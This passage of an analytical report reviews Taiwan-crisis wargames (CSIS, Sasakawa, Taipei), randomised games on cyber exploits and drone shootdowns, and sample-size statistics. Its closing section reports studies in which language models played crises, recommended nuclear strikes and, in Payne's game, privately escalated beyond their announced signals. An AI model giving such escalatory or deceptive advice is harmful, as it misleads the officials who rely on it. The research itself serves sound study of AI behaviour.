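| CSIS invasion game | China invades in 2026 | 24 | A China team |
| CSIS nuclear game | China invades in 2028 | 15 | A China team, which can recommend nuclear strikes |
| CSIS blockade game | China blockades Taiwan in 2028 | 26 | A China team, held to a fixed level of force in 21 runs |
| Sasakawa invasion game | China invades in 2026 | 1 | A Chinese command centre for the Taiwan front |
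| Institute for Indo-Pacific Security exercise | Power cuts and cyberattacks disrupt Taiwan's election in January 2028 | 1 | The script and the control team |
| Taipei exercise | Chinese government ships enter Taiwan's waters in 2030 | 1 | A China team, within a four-stage plan |

The CSIS games add up to 65 runs, and in none of them did a China team decide whether to begin.

### An invasion that always happens

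In the CSIS invasion game, each turn covers three and a half days, and most runs lasted about six turns. The designers used rules to settle the battles so that an umpire's opinion would not decide them. They based their estimate of China's capacity to land troops on the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands, and took other rules from data on weapons. But the staff judged who was winning when play stopped.

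The designers gave each assumption a most likely value and tested less likely values for many. The United States might fight at once, after two weeks or not at all, and Japan might lend its bases or stay neutral. China always decides to invade, and Taiwan always decides to resist because an immediate surrender would leave no battle to play.

This suits Cancian and colleagues, who wanted to know whether an invasion would succeed. They warn that modelling an invasion does not imply that one is likely. They quote Lonnie Henley, a retired US intelligence officer, who expects China to attack only if its leaders conclude that peaceful unification is no longer possible, a judgement that depends on politics in Taipei and Washington. The Stimson Center's *Rethinking the Threat* (2025) calls an invasion highly unlikely, partly because China's doctrine and declared policies favour measures short of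 war. If Henley is right, the trigger for a real war would be a political event that occurs before this game's first turn.

China usually lost. In the three runs with the most likely assumptions, it suffered two decisive defeats, and the third run ended in a stalemate that was going badly for it. The United States lost two aircraft carriers and between 168 and 372 aircraft in each run, and China lost an average of 138 major ships. Some of the American losses resulted from the game's design, which places two carriers in exposed positions off Okinawa at the start. They are there to deter an attack, but the designers had already decided that it would happen. With assumptions less favourable to the United States, most runs ended in stalemate and none in a clear Chinese success. (The text gives the total number of these runs as both 18 and 19, but the outcomes it lists add up to 15.) China could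 win outright only under more extreme assumptions, such as the United States staying out.

Players did choose how far the war spread. Under the likeliest assumptions, American teams had permission to bomb mainland China but never did. In the less favourable runs, about half the teams attacked Chinese air bases. One reason was the JASSM-ER, a missile the United States has in large numbers. Teams used it against the invasion fleet under the likeliest assumptions, but in the less favourable runs it could not hit ships at sea, so they aimed it at air bases and ports. Bombing a nuclear power's territory is a major political decision, yet in these games it seems to have depended partly on whether one missile could hit moving ships. Other assumptions changed too, and three runs are a small basis for comparison.

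Japan's entry into the war shows how rules can define a trigger. In the CSIS game, Japanese forces normally fight only after China attacks Japanese territory, including the American bases there. Chinese teams did so in two of the three runs with the most likely assumptions and in every run with less favourable assumptions. In the Sasakawa game, which had close to 30 participants and lasted four days, Japan joined earlier. The Taipei Times reports that Japan declared an existential threat after detecting Chinese plans to attack the bases. The invasion also failed in that game, after two weeks, and China lost 156 warships.

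### Nuclear weapons and the fear of losing

The 85 participants in the nuclear game played military commanders who could recommend nuclear strikes or a settlement. All 15 runs started from the same invasion. Five ended with a Chinese withdrawal, five with China keeping an enclave on Taiwan, and one with the destruction of the Chinese forces on the island. Three ended in full-scale nuclear war, and one had no clear result. Neither side used nuclear weapons in four of the five runs that ended in withdrawal, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

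In 12 runs, the Chinese landing force came close to defeat as China lost its transport ships between the third and fifth weeks. Seven of those 12 Chinese teams recommended using nuclear weapons, typically between 12 and 30 of them. Many feared that a decisive defeat would threaten Communist Party rule. No Chinese team recommended using them in the other three runs. This supports the idea that imminent defeat is the trigger, although 15 runs alone can't establish it. If coming close to defeat had made no difference, all seven recommendations would still have fallen within those 12 runs by chance about one time in eight.

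The players chose to use nuclear weapons, but the rules strongly influenced the situations in which they made that choice. Cancian explains that the models of conventional fighting tended to give China early success followed by setbacks. A model that favoured China later in the war might have produced far fewer desperate Chinese teams and perhaps more desperate American ones. He also warns against inferring the probability of nuclear use from these results, because political leaders, who would make the real decision, had little part in the game.

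One American team did use nuclear weapons first, after heavy losses left it so shaken that it wrongly thought it was losing. By the end of the first week, the United States and Japan had typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships. The adjudicators considered these losses normal and expected the American teams to recover. Another American team made the same mistake but accepted a bad settlement instead, which is a good reason to be careful about saying that heavy losses lead to escalation.

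What happened after Chinese nuclear use depended heavily on the American reply:

| American reply | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from the war | 2 | China keeps an enclave on Taiwan |
| Strike China's nuclear forces | 1 | China keeps an enclave on Taiwan |
| Strike cities, or military and economic targets inside them | 3 | Global nuclear war |
| Strike the Chinese forces fighting for Taiwan | 1 | A return to the situation before the war |

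Cancian recommends planning for the last of these as the best nuclear option. The logic is reasonable, since such a strike removes what China hoped to gain and spares Chinese cities, but the evidence is a single run in which the American team used fewer than ten weapons.

Conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland did not provoke nuclear use in these games. The 2023 study had advised the United States not to plan on such strikes because of the risk of escalation, but the 2024 study advises against ruling them out. Players' reactions in 15 games are limited evidence for such a major change in advice.

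The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, found in its own tabletop exercise on Taiwan that the American-led coalition would face especially strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, and that the United States would run short of precision-guided conventional weapons. In the CSIS games, by contrast, dwindling stocks of these weapons did not lead to nuclear use, and Chinese teams were nearly always the first to use nuclear weapons. One possible explanation is that whichever side expects to lose is tempted to use nuclear weapons, and that this expectation depends on the assumptions about ships and missiles.

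### A blockade without fixed limits

Five of the CSIS blockade runs come closer to showing how a war might start, because players could back down. In the other 21, the designers held each side to a set level of force. China's levels rose from coast guards boarding merchant ships to submarines and mines, then open attacks at sea, and finally a wider war. Taiwan and the United States had four levels of their own.

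Teams at a fixed escalation level cannot escalate further, but these runs show why they might want to. When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out of the fighting, Taiwan lost 40 per cent of its incoming supply ships. If no more fuel arrived, natural gas would run out in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. Washington would then have to choose between fighting and watching Taiwan give in, under pressure from falling fuel stocks rather than a dramatic event.

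In the five free-play runs, teams could escalate, de-escalate or negotiate a way out. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that most teams were reluctant to escalate but often took small steps to signal resolve, and their opponents responded with steps of their own. Naval forces exchanged fire in all five runs. Two runs became general wars, in which American missiles hit the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan.

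Cancian describes these wars as a spiral and names no single event that started them. A government that prepared only for a sunken ship or a stolen model could therefore miss the danger in a series of signals, each of which its own officials thought modest. Five runs are too few to estimate the odds of war with any precision, though, since two wars in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent.

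The rules also made it harder for players to stop. Play began after China had announced the blockade and Taiwan had decided to resist. At CSIS's *Report Launch*, the speakers said that Xi Jinping had decided to change the status quo "for whatever reason" and offered long-held plans, internal pressures or a Taiwanese provocation as possibilities. If the China team received no clearer motive, it had little basis for judging what would allow Xi to end the blockade. An apology might satisfy a leader responding to a speech in Taipei, but probably not one carrying out a ten-year plan. The designers also excluded nuclear weapons, which removed the strongest reason for either side to stop short of a general war.

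### When nobody plays China

The Institute for Indo-Pacific Security's exercise had teams of retired senior officials for Japan, the United States and Taiwan, but none for China. As in RAND's exercises, the designers wrote the adversary's actions. They planned three moves of rising severity and let the control team add events within each one.

All three teams tried to calm the first crisis, over the disrupted election. In the second, months later, China announces military exercises that amount to a blockade while Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, is in the United States. The Taiwan team decided that he would fly home on schedule and that it would wait 72 hours before calling the exercises a blockade. The American team agreed to escort his plane, with Japanese support. The control team let the plane land, with Chinese fighters flying alongside the escorts. The scenario might have turned into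 a war if the control team had ruled that two of the aircraft collided.

The control team then announced that China had installed a radar on Mianhua, an uninhabited Taiwanese islet. The Japanese team sent ground troops to Japan's south-western islands and suggested that Japan would establish diplomatic relations with Taiwan if China did not withdraw. This response surprised the other teams and the control team. It is probably the exercise's best evidence about a trigger, because the designers had not expected Japan to take the radar so seriously. The islet is less than 90 miles from Japanese territory, a fact that a planner in Washington could easily overlook.

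But recent news may have made the Japanese team quicker to declare a threat to national survival over the radar. Days before the exercise, Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, had told parliament that a naval blockade of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival.

In the third move, China put its nuclear forces on alert. The Japanese team changed Japan's policy to allow American nuclear weapons on its soil, but the American team did not respond to the offer. The Taiwan team asked for American nuclear protection and threatened to declare independence if China used nuclear weapons against the island. Real Chinese leaders might have seen the Japanese decision as a reason to escalate further or as a warning to stop. The exercise had no China team, so it could show only how the three partners responded to pressure that kept rising.

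The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, used the same method in an exercise called Energy Siege. FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025) describes three scenarios, the second of which escalates directly from the first. The third explores what might happen if the United States and its G7 allies did not intervene immediately. The designers therefore chose some of the defenders' behaviour as well as China's.

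### The Taipei exercise and a move played twice

In a two-day exercise in Taipei, a China team faced a Taiwan team that tried to avoid a war. The exercise concentrated on military operations and largely left out politics and economics. Domino Theory, a news site, reports that 19 former senior officers from Taiwan, Japan and the United States took part, while the Taipei Times mentions nine retired generals.

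When Chinese warships came within 12 nautical miles of the coast, the Taiwan team raised its forces' readiness but refused to fire first, because it did not want to be responsible for starting a war or dragging in the United States and Japan. By the end of the first day, the China team had seized Pratas, a Taiwanese-held island, blockaded Taiwan, sunk a coast guard vessel and fired missiles that landed east of Midway. The Taiwan team condemned China at a press conference and did not try to retake Pratas.

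Lee Hsi-min, a retired Taiwanese admiral on the control team, required the team to redo its last move and told its members to "go home tonight and think about how to respond". The next day, Chinese forces captured the Penghu islands and three cities on Taiwan's east coast, and the exercise ended in an all-out battle on the main island.

The organisers wanted to expose weak points in Taiwan's defences. Alexander Huang, who chairs the Council on Strategic and Wargaming Studies, said they aimed the attack at Penghu and the east coast to challenge conventional assumptions, because the eastern defences were "undeniably very weak". He also complained that frontline troops have no clear rules on Chinese intrusions short of war. The control team accepted that the Taiwan team had no perfect choice, but wanted officials to decide in advance what troops should do when Chinese forces cross the 12-mile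 line. A press conference does not settle that question, so Lee had a sensible training reason to ask for another answer.

Lee's decision makes the exercise almost useless as evidence about de-escalation, because nobody saw how the China team would have responded to restraint. The plan had four stages and ended in a full-scale invasion, so the China team would quite possibly have attacked whatever the Taiwan team did. Restraint may also have been a poor choice after the loss of an island and a ship. But Lee could have let the move stand and ruled that Pratas was lost, which would have shown a consequence of restraint. He could also have asked the China team to write down its next move, which would have taken ten minutes.

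The final battle is equally weak evidence of where China would attack. The Taipei Times, citing the magazine Global Views, reports that the American team thought a landing on the east coast would be highly unexpected and very risky for China because of the difficult terrain. The designers had good reason to test that coast whether or not China intended to land there.

### Chips as a reason for war

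None of these exercises makes AI chips or an AI lead China's reason for attacking. Most assume that China wants control of Taiwan. Chips appear as part of the damage. Cancian, for example, notes that a blockade would restrict chip production and so affect every country. Domino Theory reports that another Taiwanese tabletop exercise, also set in 2030, included a session on semiconductors and AI, but its designers kept the crisis below open war and asked how markets, workers and industries would cope. Governments may have classified games in which China attacks for chips, but these public games provide no support for the use of that trigger in the AI exercises.

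If China invaded Taiwan because of chips, that could change what counts as winning. CSIS scored its invasion games by whether Taiwan remained autonomous. In the most likely runs it did, but the island was left without electricity or basic services, so chip plants could not operate. That outcome would be a disaster for a Chinese government that wanted to rule Taiwan, but one that mainly wanted to cut off America's supply of new chips would have achieved part of its aim despite losing the war.

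It would also be harder to persuade such a government to stop. CSIS recommends preparing settlements that let China withdraw without humiliation, which makes sense if its leaders fear for their position at home. Such a settlement would be worth less to leaders who believed that a working Taiwanese chip industry would soon give the United States a permanent lead in AI. They might prefer a long blockade to a dignified withdrawal, particularly if they expected the AI race to last several more years. A China team weighing this would also need the option, which the CSIS teams never had, of leaving Taiwan alone and spending the money on Chinese chip plants.

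## Wargames in which the event is varied at random

Every group in the Taiwan exercises faced a Chinese attack or mounting Chinese pressure, so nobody can say how the same people would have behaved without it. To allow such comparisons, some political scientists have many groups play the same crisis but randomly vary one feature of it between groups. If groups with different versions behave differently by more than chance would explain, the changed feature is probably the reason.

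Groups are assigned to versions at random because their members differ. One group may include a retired general who favours early strikes, and another a diplomat who wants to keep talking. A coin toss is equally likely to give the general's group either version, so with enough groups, the players of the two versions end up much alike. Running both versions in the same weeks also helps, because outside news then affects both.

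Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend wargames for studying rare events that leave little other evidence. They give four reasons to expect players to behave somewhat like real decision-makers: games absorb people more than questionnaires do, the players are often experts, they have to argue with one another, and they face the consequences of their decisions. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, welcomes the method but thinks it is a leap to assume that players behave like leaders who could lose cities and millions of lives. She also questions the advice to use wargames for explanation rather than prediction. If a well-designed game, repeated many times, shows that an event makes a strike more likely, researchers should revise their expectations about real crises too.

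To compare groups, the designers must keep one group's crisis from diverging from another's, which limits what the games can include. In both games below, each team responds to a scripted crisis, with no opponent and no adjudication. The players never face the consequences of their choices, which Lin-Greenberg and colleagues include in their definition of a wargame. The designers insert the event and the players choose only the response, so these games are close to RAND's Day After exercises with a comparison group added.

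### A way into a rival's nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how hacking might affect the use of nuclear weapons. Between May 2018 and May 2020, 580 people in 115 teams played their game at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory, and online. Each team of four to six plays the cabinet of "Our State", which has a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength called "Other State". In the first crisis, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each crisis, the team writes a plan and ticks its actions on a list of 16 options ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack.

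Two handouts contained the random part. One told the team whether it had an "exploit", a secret way to break into the system through which Other State commands its nuclear forces. The exploit would probably work and would stop Other State from launching, but nobody knew for how long. The other handout told the team whether it had a "vulnerability", meaning that Other State had the same kind of access to Our State's system. The wording of the two was nearly identical. This produced four versions of the game:

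| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Teams in second crisis | Nuclear attack, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 26 | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 27 in the first crisis, 24 in the second | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 23 | 0 |
| Neither | 28% | 24 | 0 |

In the game, no team with only a vulnerability launched its weapons. Many players said that the vulnerability had held them back, often because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Many strategists would have expected the vulnerability to be the dangerous discovery, since a government that may soon be unable to launch its weapons has a reason to launch them now.

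Judging by the percentages, about eight of the 50 teams with the exploit launched, and none of the 47 without it did. If the exploit had made no difference, all eight launching teams would have had it by chance about one time in 270. The smaller gaps in the table are much less certain. The exploit-only teams launched more often than the teams with both, but only by roughly five teams to three, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about three times in ten. For the gap in nuclear alerts during the first crisis, the figure is about one in seven.

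The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of the exploit-only teams and 92 per cent of the teams with both broke into Other State's nuclear command. So did just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit, which wrote one into their plans. Forty-three teams described a campaign to disable or destroy Other State's nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four planned not to use it. Although the break-in would have blinded a nuclear power in the middle of a war, players often called it a "less escalatory option" because it was covert.

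Schneider and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence. Both handouts contained the same doubts, but players tended to believe that their own exploit would work and that they could fix their own vulnerability, even though, according to the handout, it was unclear how. The vulnerability also created a slower danger, because some teams handed launch authority to lower commanders or automatic systems to make sure of retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system alone, so a hacker could have started a nuclear war.

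The invasion in the second crisis, the most dramatic event in the game, had a mixed effect. In the first crisis, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. In the second, 85 per cent ordered air attacks and 81 per cent put nuclear forces on alert, but only 37 per cent invaded Other State and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. This part of the evidence is weaker because teams that played both crises played them in the same order, and teams were not randomly assigned to face the invasion.

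The designers made the exploit and the vulnerability far more powerful than real ones are likely to be. They reasoned that if even an extreme cyber threat had no effect, a realistic one would hardly have any. This strengthens the result for the vulnerability, since even a very alarming discovery did not push teams into striking first. But it weakens the result for the exploit, because a real government would rarely have a tool this good. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later paper, argues that the feasibility of such an attack depends on the structure of the network, and that highly centralised command systems can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

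### A drone or a crewed plane

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes a smaller game in which the event itself varies. Two invented countries, Katunia and the US ally Dakastan, are in a territorial dispute, and Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed MC-12 Liberty for three. In the crewed version, all four people on board died. The 28 players had military experience, and half of them had worked in air defence or with drones. They acted as planners at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to their commander.

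All three teams that lost the crewed plane recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost the drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were all randomly assigned the crewed plane.

That figure depends on how an analyst counts one team's plan. Two of the three teams wanted to hit Katunian military facilities to weaken the country's ability to attack again. The third planned to strike forces and installations that got in the way of recovering the bodies. An analyst who called this a rescue operation rather than retaliation would count two strikes on one side of the comparison and none on the other, a result that chance would produce one time in seven.

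The discussions help to explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone made jokes ("Where do you bury the survivors?") and called it a mostly disposable asset. Players who had lost a crew said that the gloves were off, and two of the three teams sent troops into Katunia to bring back the remains. But both groups talked mostly about practical aims, such as preventing the next attack and protecting America's reputation. Anger seems to have made players more willing to take risks to achieve these aims.

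The drone teams proposed public condemnation, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. These steps were more coercive than what the United States was doing before, so the loss of the drone was also a trigger, though for a lower level of escalation. The intuition that a hostile and public act forces a government to respond held in all seven games, but the act did not force a violent response.

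All four crew members always died in the crewed version of the game, so its results don't show whether players were responding to the loss of a crewed aircraft or to the deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore gave 158 American military officers a questionnaire with a similar story, in which the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers rated their preferred response on a five-point scale from no action to a limited airstrike. They preferred stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than an uncrewed one even when the pilot survived, so deaths do not fully explain the difference.

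Restraint after an attack may also invite more attacks. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. A country can send a drone where it would not risk a pilot, and its rival can shoot the drone down without expecting a war. A government that looked only at the response to each incident would miss the growing number of incidents.

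### How much a few runs can establish

Wargame reports often note that something happened in every run. Whether that is impressive depends on the number of runs. If a group has a chance *p* of escalating, the chance that *n* groups in a row all escalate is *pⁿ*. Four out of four sounds conclusive, but setting

*p*⁴ = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 0.47. Even if only 47 per cent of such groups would escalate, four out of four would still do so one time in 20. By the usual one-sided 95 per cent standard, which rules out a rate only if it would produce so extreme a result less than 5 per cent of the time, the true rate could therefore be as low as 47 per cent. If none of six groups escalates, the equation is (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.05, and the true rate could be as high as 39 per cent.

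| Runs | If all escalate, the true rate could be as low as | If none escalates, it could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 6 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 47 | 94% | 6% |

All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted to attack the rogue agent, so the share of similar groups that would want to attack could be anywhere from about half to all. The AI Futures Project saw cyberattacks in each of more than 30 runs, which puts the rate of cyberattacks above 90 per cent for similar groups that start with a stolen model.

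The drone and crewed-plane results are stronger evidence together than separately. Teams struck in none of the four drone games, which is consistent with a strike rate of up to 53 per cent, and in all three crewed-plane games, which is consistent with a rate as low as 37 per cent. A rate of 45 per cent for both would therefore fit either result alone. But if 45 per cent were the true rate for every team, the two results would occur together less than one time in 100.

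These calculations assume that each group has the same chance of escalating and that no group affects another. Real runs rarely meet these conditions, because the same facilitator may lead all of them or the players may be colleagues who learned the same doctrine. Four groups from one staff college could provide little more evidence about officers in general than one group would. Players within a team are even less independent, which is why Lin-Greenberg counts seven games and not 28 players. He also warns that samples this small prevent statistical inference, and uses the games mainly to study the players' reasoning.

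Detecting a small effect takes far more groups. Suppose 60 per cent of groups order a strike when there is no theft and 70 per cent do when there is one. Designers would need about 350 groups in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5 per cent level. With four people in a group, that is 2,800 players in total. A public game is unlikely to recruit that many officials, so randomised wargames can realistically find only large effects.

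### Students, officials and invented countries

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it does not make them resemble a real cabinet. Schneider and colleagues' players ranged from students to a former head of state. Just over half called themselves senior professionals, 27 per cent had government experience, and about 16 per cent had expertise in nuclear policy or technology. Lin-Greenberg's players were more like the people who would fill their roles in a real crisis, but those roles were to advise a commander. Elected leaders may care more about public opinion, which could make them more eager to avenge a dead crew or more afraid of a war.

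The evidence is divided on whether experts play differently. Lin-Greenberg cites Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) among studies that suggest they do, and Kertzer (2020) for the view that the gap is overstated. Andrew Reddie, who designs experimental wargames, listed the difference between elite and non-elite play among the field's open questions in his slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, nuclear and cyber specialists were among those who used the exploit, so expertise did not reliably prevent the mistake that worried the designers. The article leaves a full comparison of experts and others to later research.

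Games played by students may predict how an event changes officials' decisions better than they predict how often officials would strike. If officials are more cautious than students in every version of a game, the students' results will overstate how often governments strike but may still show correctly that crew deaths make strikes more likely. The results would be misleading about the event's effect if experts reacted differently to the event itself, for example because they knew how rarely a cyber exploit works as promised.

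Players in both games knew that no real city was at risk. In an online version of the nuclear game, 97.5 per cent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who read the same material as a survey. This suggests that players paid attention, but not that they felt the fear leaders would feel in a real crisis. Real cases offer a partial check. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 the United States responded to Iran's destruction of a $130 million navy drone with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. These cases fit the results of the drone game, though Lin-Greenberg chose them as illustrations and not as a random sample. Reid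 Pauly's archival study of Cold War games provides another way to compare players with leaders.

Invented countries help officials to speak without revealing secrets, and they remove loyalties that might affect the result. But players may bring those loyalties back by imagining real countries. In the nuclear game, 59 per cent of players said they had thought of a particular country while playing, naming places as different as Kuwait and North Korea. A team imagining China will probably weigh an invasion differently from a team imagining Venezuela. Random assignment should spread these associations across the versions, so they add noise more than bias.

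Both games also stop after the first response, so they cannot show an escalating exchange like the one in the CSIS blockade game. Katunia, for example, might have answered a strike on its missile site with an apology or with a larger attack. The games measure how an event affects people's first recommendations, but not whether a war would follow.

### A theft assigned by chance

No published wargame appears to have randomly assigned the theft of model weights or an automation milestone as the crisis trigger. The closest is a US–China game about the use of AI-enabled weapons in battle. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear risk, but its recent example, a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, was not specifically experimental.

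Existing results suggest different responses to a stolen model. A theft kills nobody, so the response may be more like the one to the drone. The government would also learn that a rival can get into its most valuable systems, and a similar discovery made teams in the nuclear game more careful. But the drone teams were calm partly because they thought the wreck had little value. One officer said that if they had lost an extremely sensitive aircraft, they could have sent special forces or carried out a strike. A government that believes the stolen model will decide the balance of power may reason the same way.

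A game could separate the effect of a shrinking lead from the effect of a theft by using four versions, as Schneider and colleagues did. The rival could steal the leading model and catch up, steal a model that turns out to be obsolete, catch up through its own research, or neither steal a model nor catch up. If teams struck as often when the rival caught up through its own research as they did after a theft, the shrinking lead would be the trigger, and better security would not remove it. If they struck mainly after thefts, including thefts of an obsolete model, the break-in itself would matter more.

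The designers would have to avoid choosing the versions to suit a client. Lawfare warns that a sponsor may steer a wargame towards results that justify a particular programme, and random assignment does not prevent a sponsor from making the theft in the briefing as frightening as possible. Publishing the briefings and the planned comparisons before the first run would help. The number of players needed is manageable. With 20 groups in each of the four versions, fewer than Schneider and colleagues recruited, designers would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the theft's effect if it raised the share of groups ordering a strike from 40 to 70 per cent.

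## Wargames played by language models

Randomised wargames need more officials than most organisers can recruit, so some researchers use language models as players instead. A program can run the same crisis hundreds of times, changing only one sentence of the briefing. The models don't get tired or remember earlier runs.

Armed forces are also testing language models for planning and advice. A second purpose of these games is therefore to learn how a model behaves in a crisis, which a government needs to know if it might consult one. But a model's dangerous advice in a game is not evidence that a president would act the same way.

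### How a model takes a turn

Rivera and colleagues ran one of the early experiments, using models from 2023. Eight copies of the same model played eight countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a program sent every copy a description of its country, the history so far and a list of permitted actions. The copy wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning and then named up to three actions, plus any messages to other countries. Another model, the adjudicator, described the consequences, and fixed rules adjusted each country's military strength and economy.

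The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three openings. These are the average escalation scores:

| Model | No opening event | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Changing the opening event shifted a model's score by about four points at most, while switching to a different model shifted the score by as much as 16. Choosing the model is therefore a design decision, much like choosing the players for a human game. GPT-4-Base, which had no training to follow instructions or avoid harm, chose nuclear strikes for about 7 per cent of its actions, while GPT-4 chose none.

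These models are obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The scores are also hard to interpret because they add up actions, and Llama-2-Chat took fewer than half as many actions as GPT-3.5. After the invasion, 4.8 per cent of Llama-2-Chat's actions were violent, compared with 0.6 per cent of GPT-3.5's, yet its score was only a quarter of GPT-3.5's. Even the scenario that opened without an event was not entirely peaceful, because the designers had given some countries the goal of overturning the existing order.

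### The same crisis for experts and models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and language models played the same wargame. The researchers recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams, each playing senior US officials in 2026. In the scenario, boats of China's maritime militia are crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and some have fired at a helicopter. The American commander wants to use a new AI system that can select targets and fire at them without human approval.

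The designers randomly varied how often the weapon had assessed threats correctly in tests (70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent of the time) and how much training its crew had (basic or extensive). Each team recommended when the ships could fire and how much control the AI could have over the weapon.

Three days later in the story, the system has opened fire and killed Chinese militia members. This happens in every run, whatever the team recommended, but China's response varies at random. In one version, Xi Jinping has said in a secret speech that the time is right for unification, and China claims control of the sea and air around Taiwan. In the other, China condemns the shooting, announces exercises and calls for calm, and its boats leave the carrier group alone.

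Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then played the crisis separately from the humans. A model played 80 games per set-up, ten for each of the eight combinations of weapon accuracy, training and Chinese response. One model wrote the whole conversation among six imaginary officials before choosing their actions.

| What the designers varied | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
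| Accuracy of the weapon | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Training of the crew | No effect | Effect | No effect |
| China's response to the deaths | Effect | Effect | Effect |

China's behaviour after the shooting changed how both people and models responded. This is some of the best evidence in these studies that a rival's apparent intentions affect what follows an incident. The experiment found no effect from accuracy or training, but that result is weaker evidence. With about 24 human teams on each side of a comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly 40 percentage points or more in how often teams chose an action.

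The agreement was also much weaker on individual actions. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, came closest to the experts, choosing 16 of 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ significantly from theirs, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI choose targets if a human decided when to fire, so neither was consistently more aggressive or more cautious than the experts.

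On another measure, GPT-4 was closest to human teams. After a restrained first move, human teams took aggressive action in the second move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The choice of the most human-like model could therefore depend on whether a researcher cares more about individual actions or consistency.

The conversations were much less human. The imaginary officials made short statements and rarely disagreed, a pattern that Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling a model that every player was a strict pacifist, or that every player was an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to its choices. The models' inability to represent even these exaggerated differences is a serious problem for studying triggers, because a theft or an attack may lead to war under one president and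 to talks under another.

### A deadline in the briefing

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played both sides of a nuclear crisis. One country had better technology and about 1,900 nuclear warheads, while the other had a larger army and about 350 warheads. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

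On each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its rival's next step. It then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. The 30 possible actions, adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, run from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The two sides move at the same time, and the program converts their actions into gains and losses of territory. A nuclear-level action also carries a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that moves the action up the ladder by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knows the escalation was unintended.

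Separating signals from actions makes it possible to detect bluffing. At low levels of escalation, Claude did roughly what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. In the range that includes the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Threats seldom led the other side to back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable reply, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

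By Payne's count, tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for battlefield military targets, were used in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases random accidents built into the game turned less severe escalations by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

In nine games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other 12, the briefing set a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups:

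| GPT-5.2 | No special deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Typical highest action | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | Threatening a strategic nuclear attack |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

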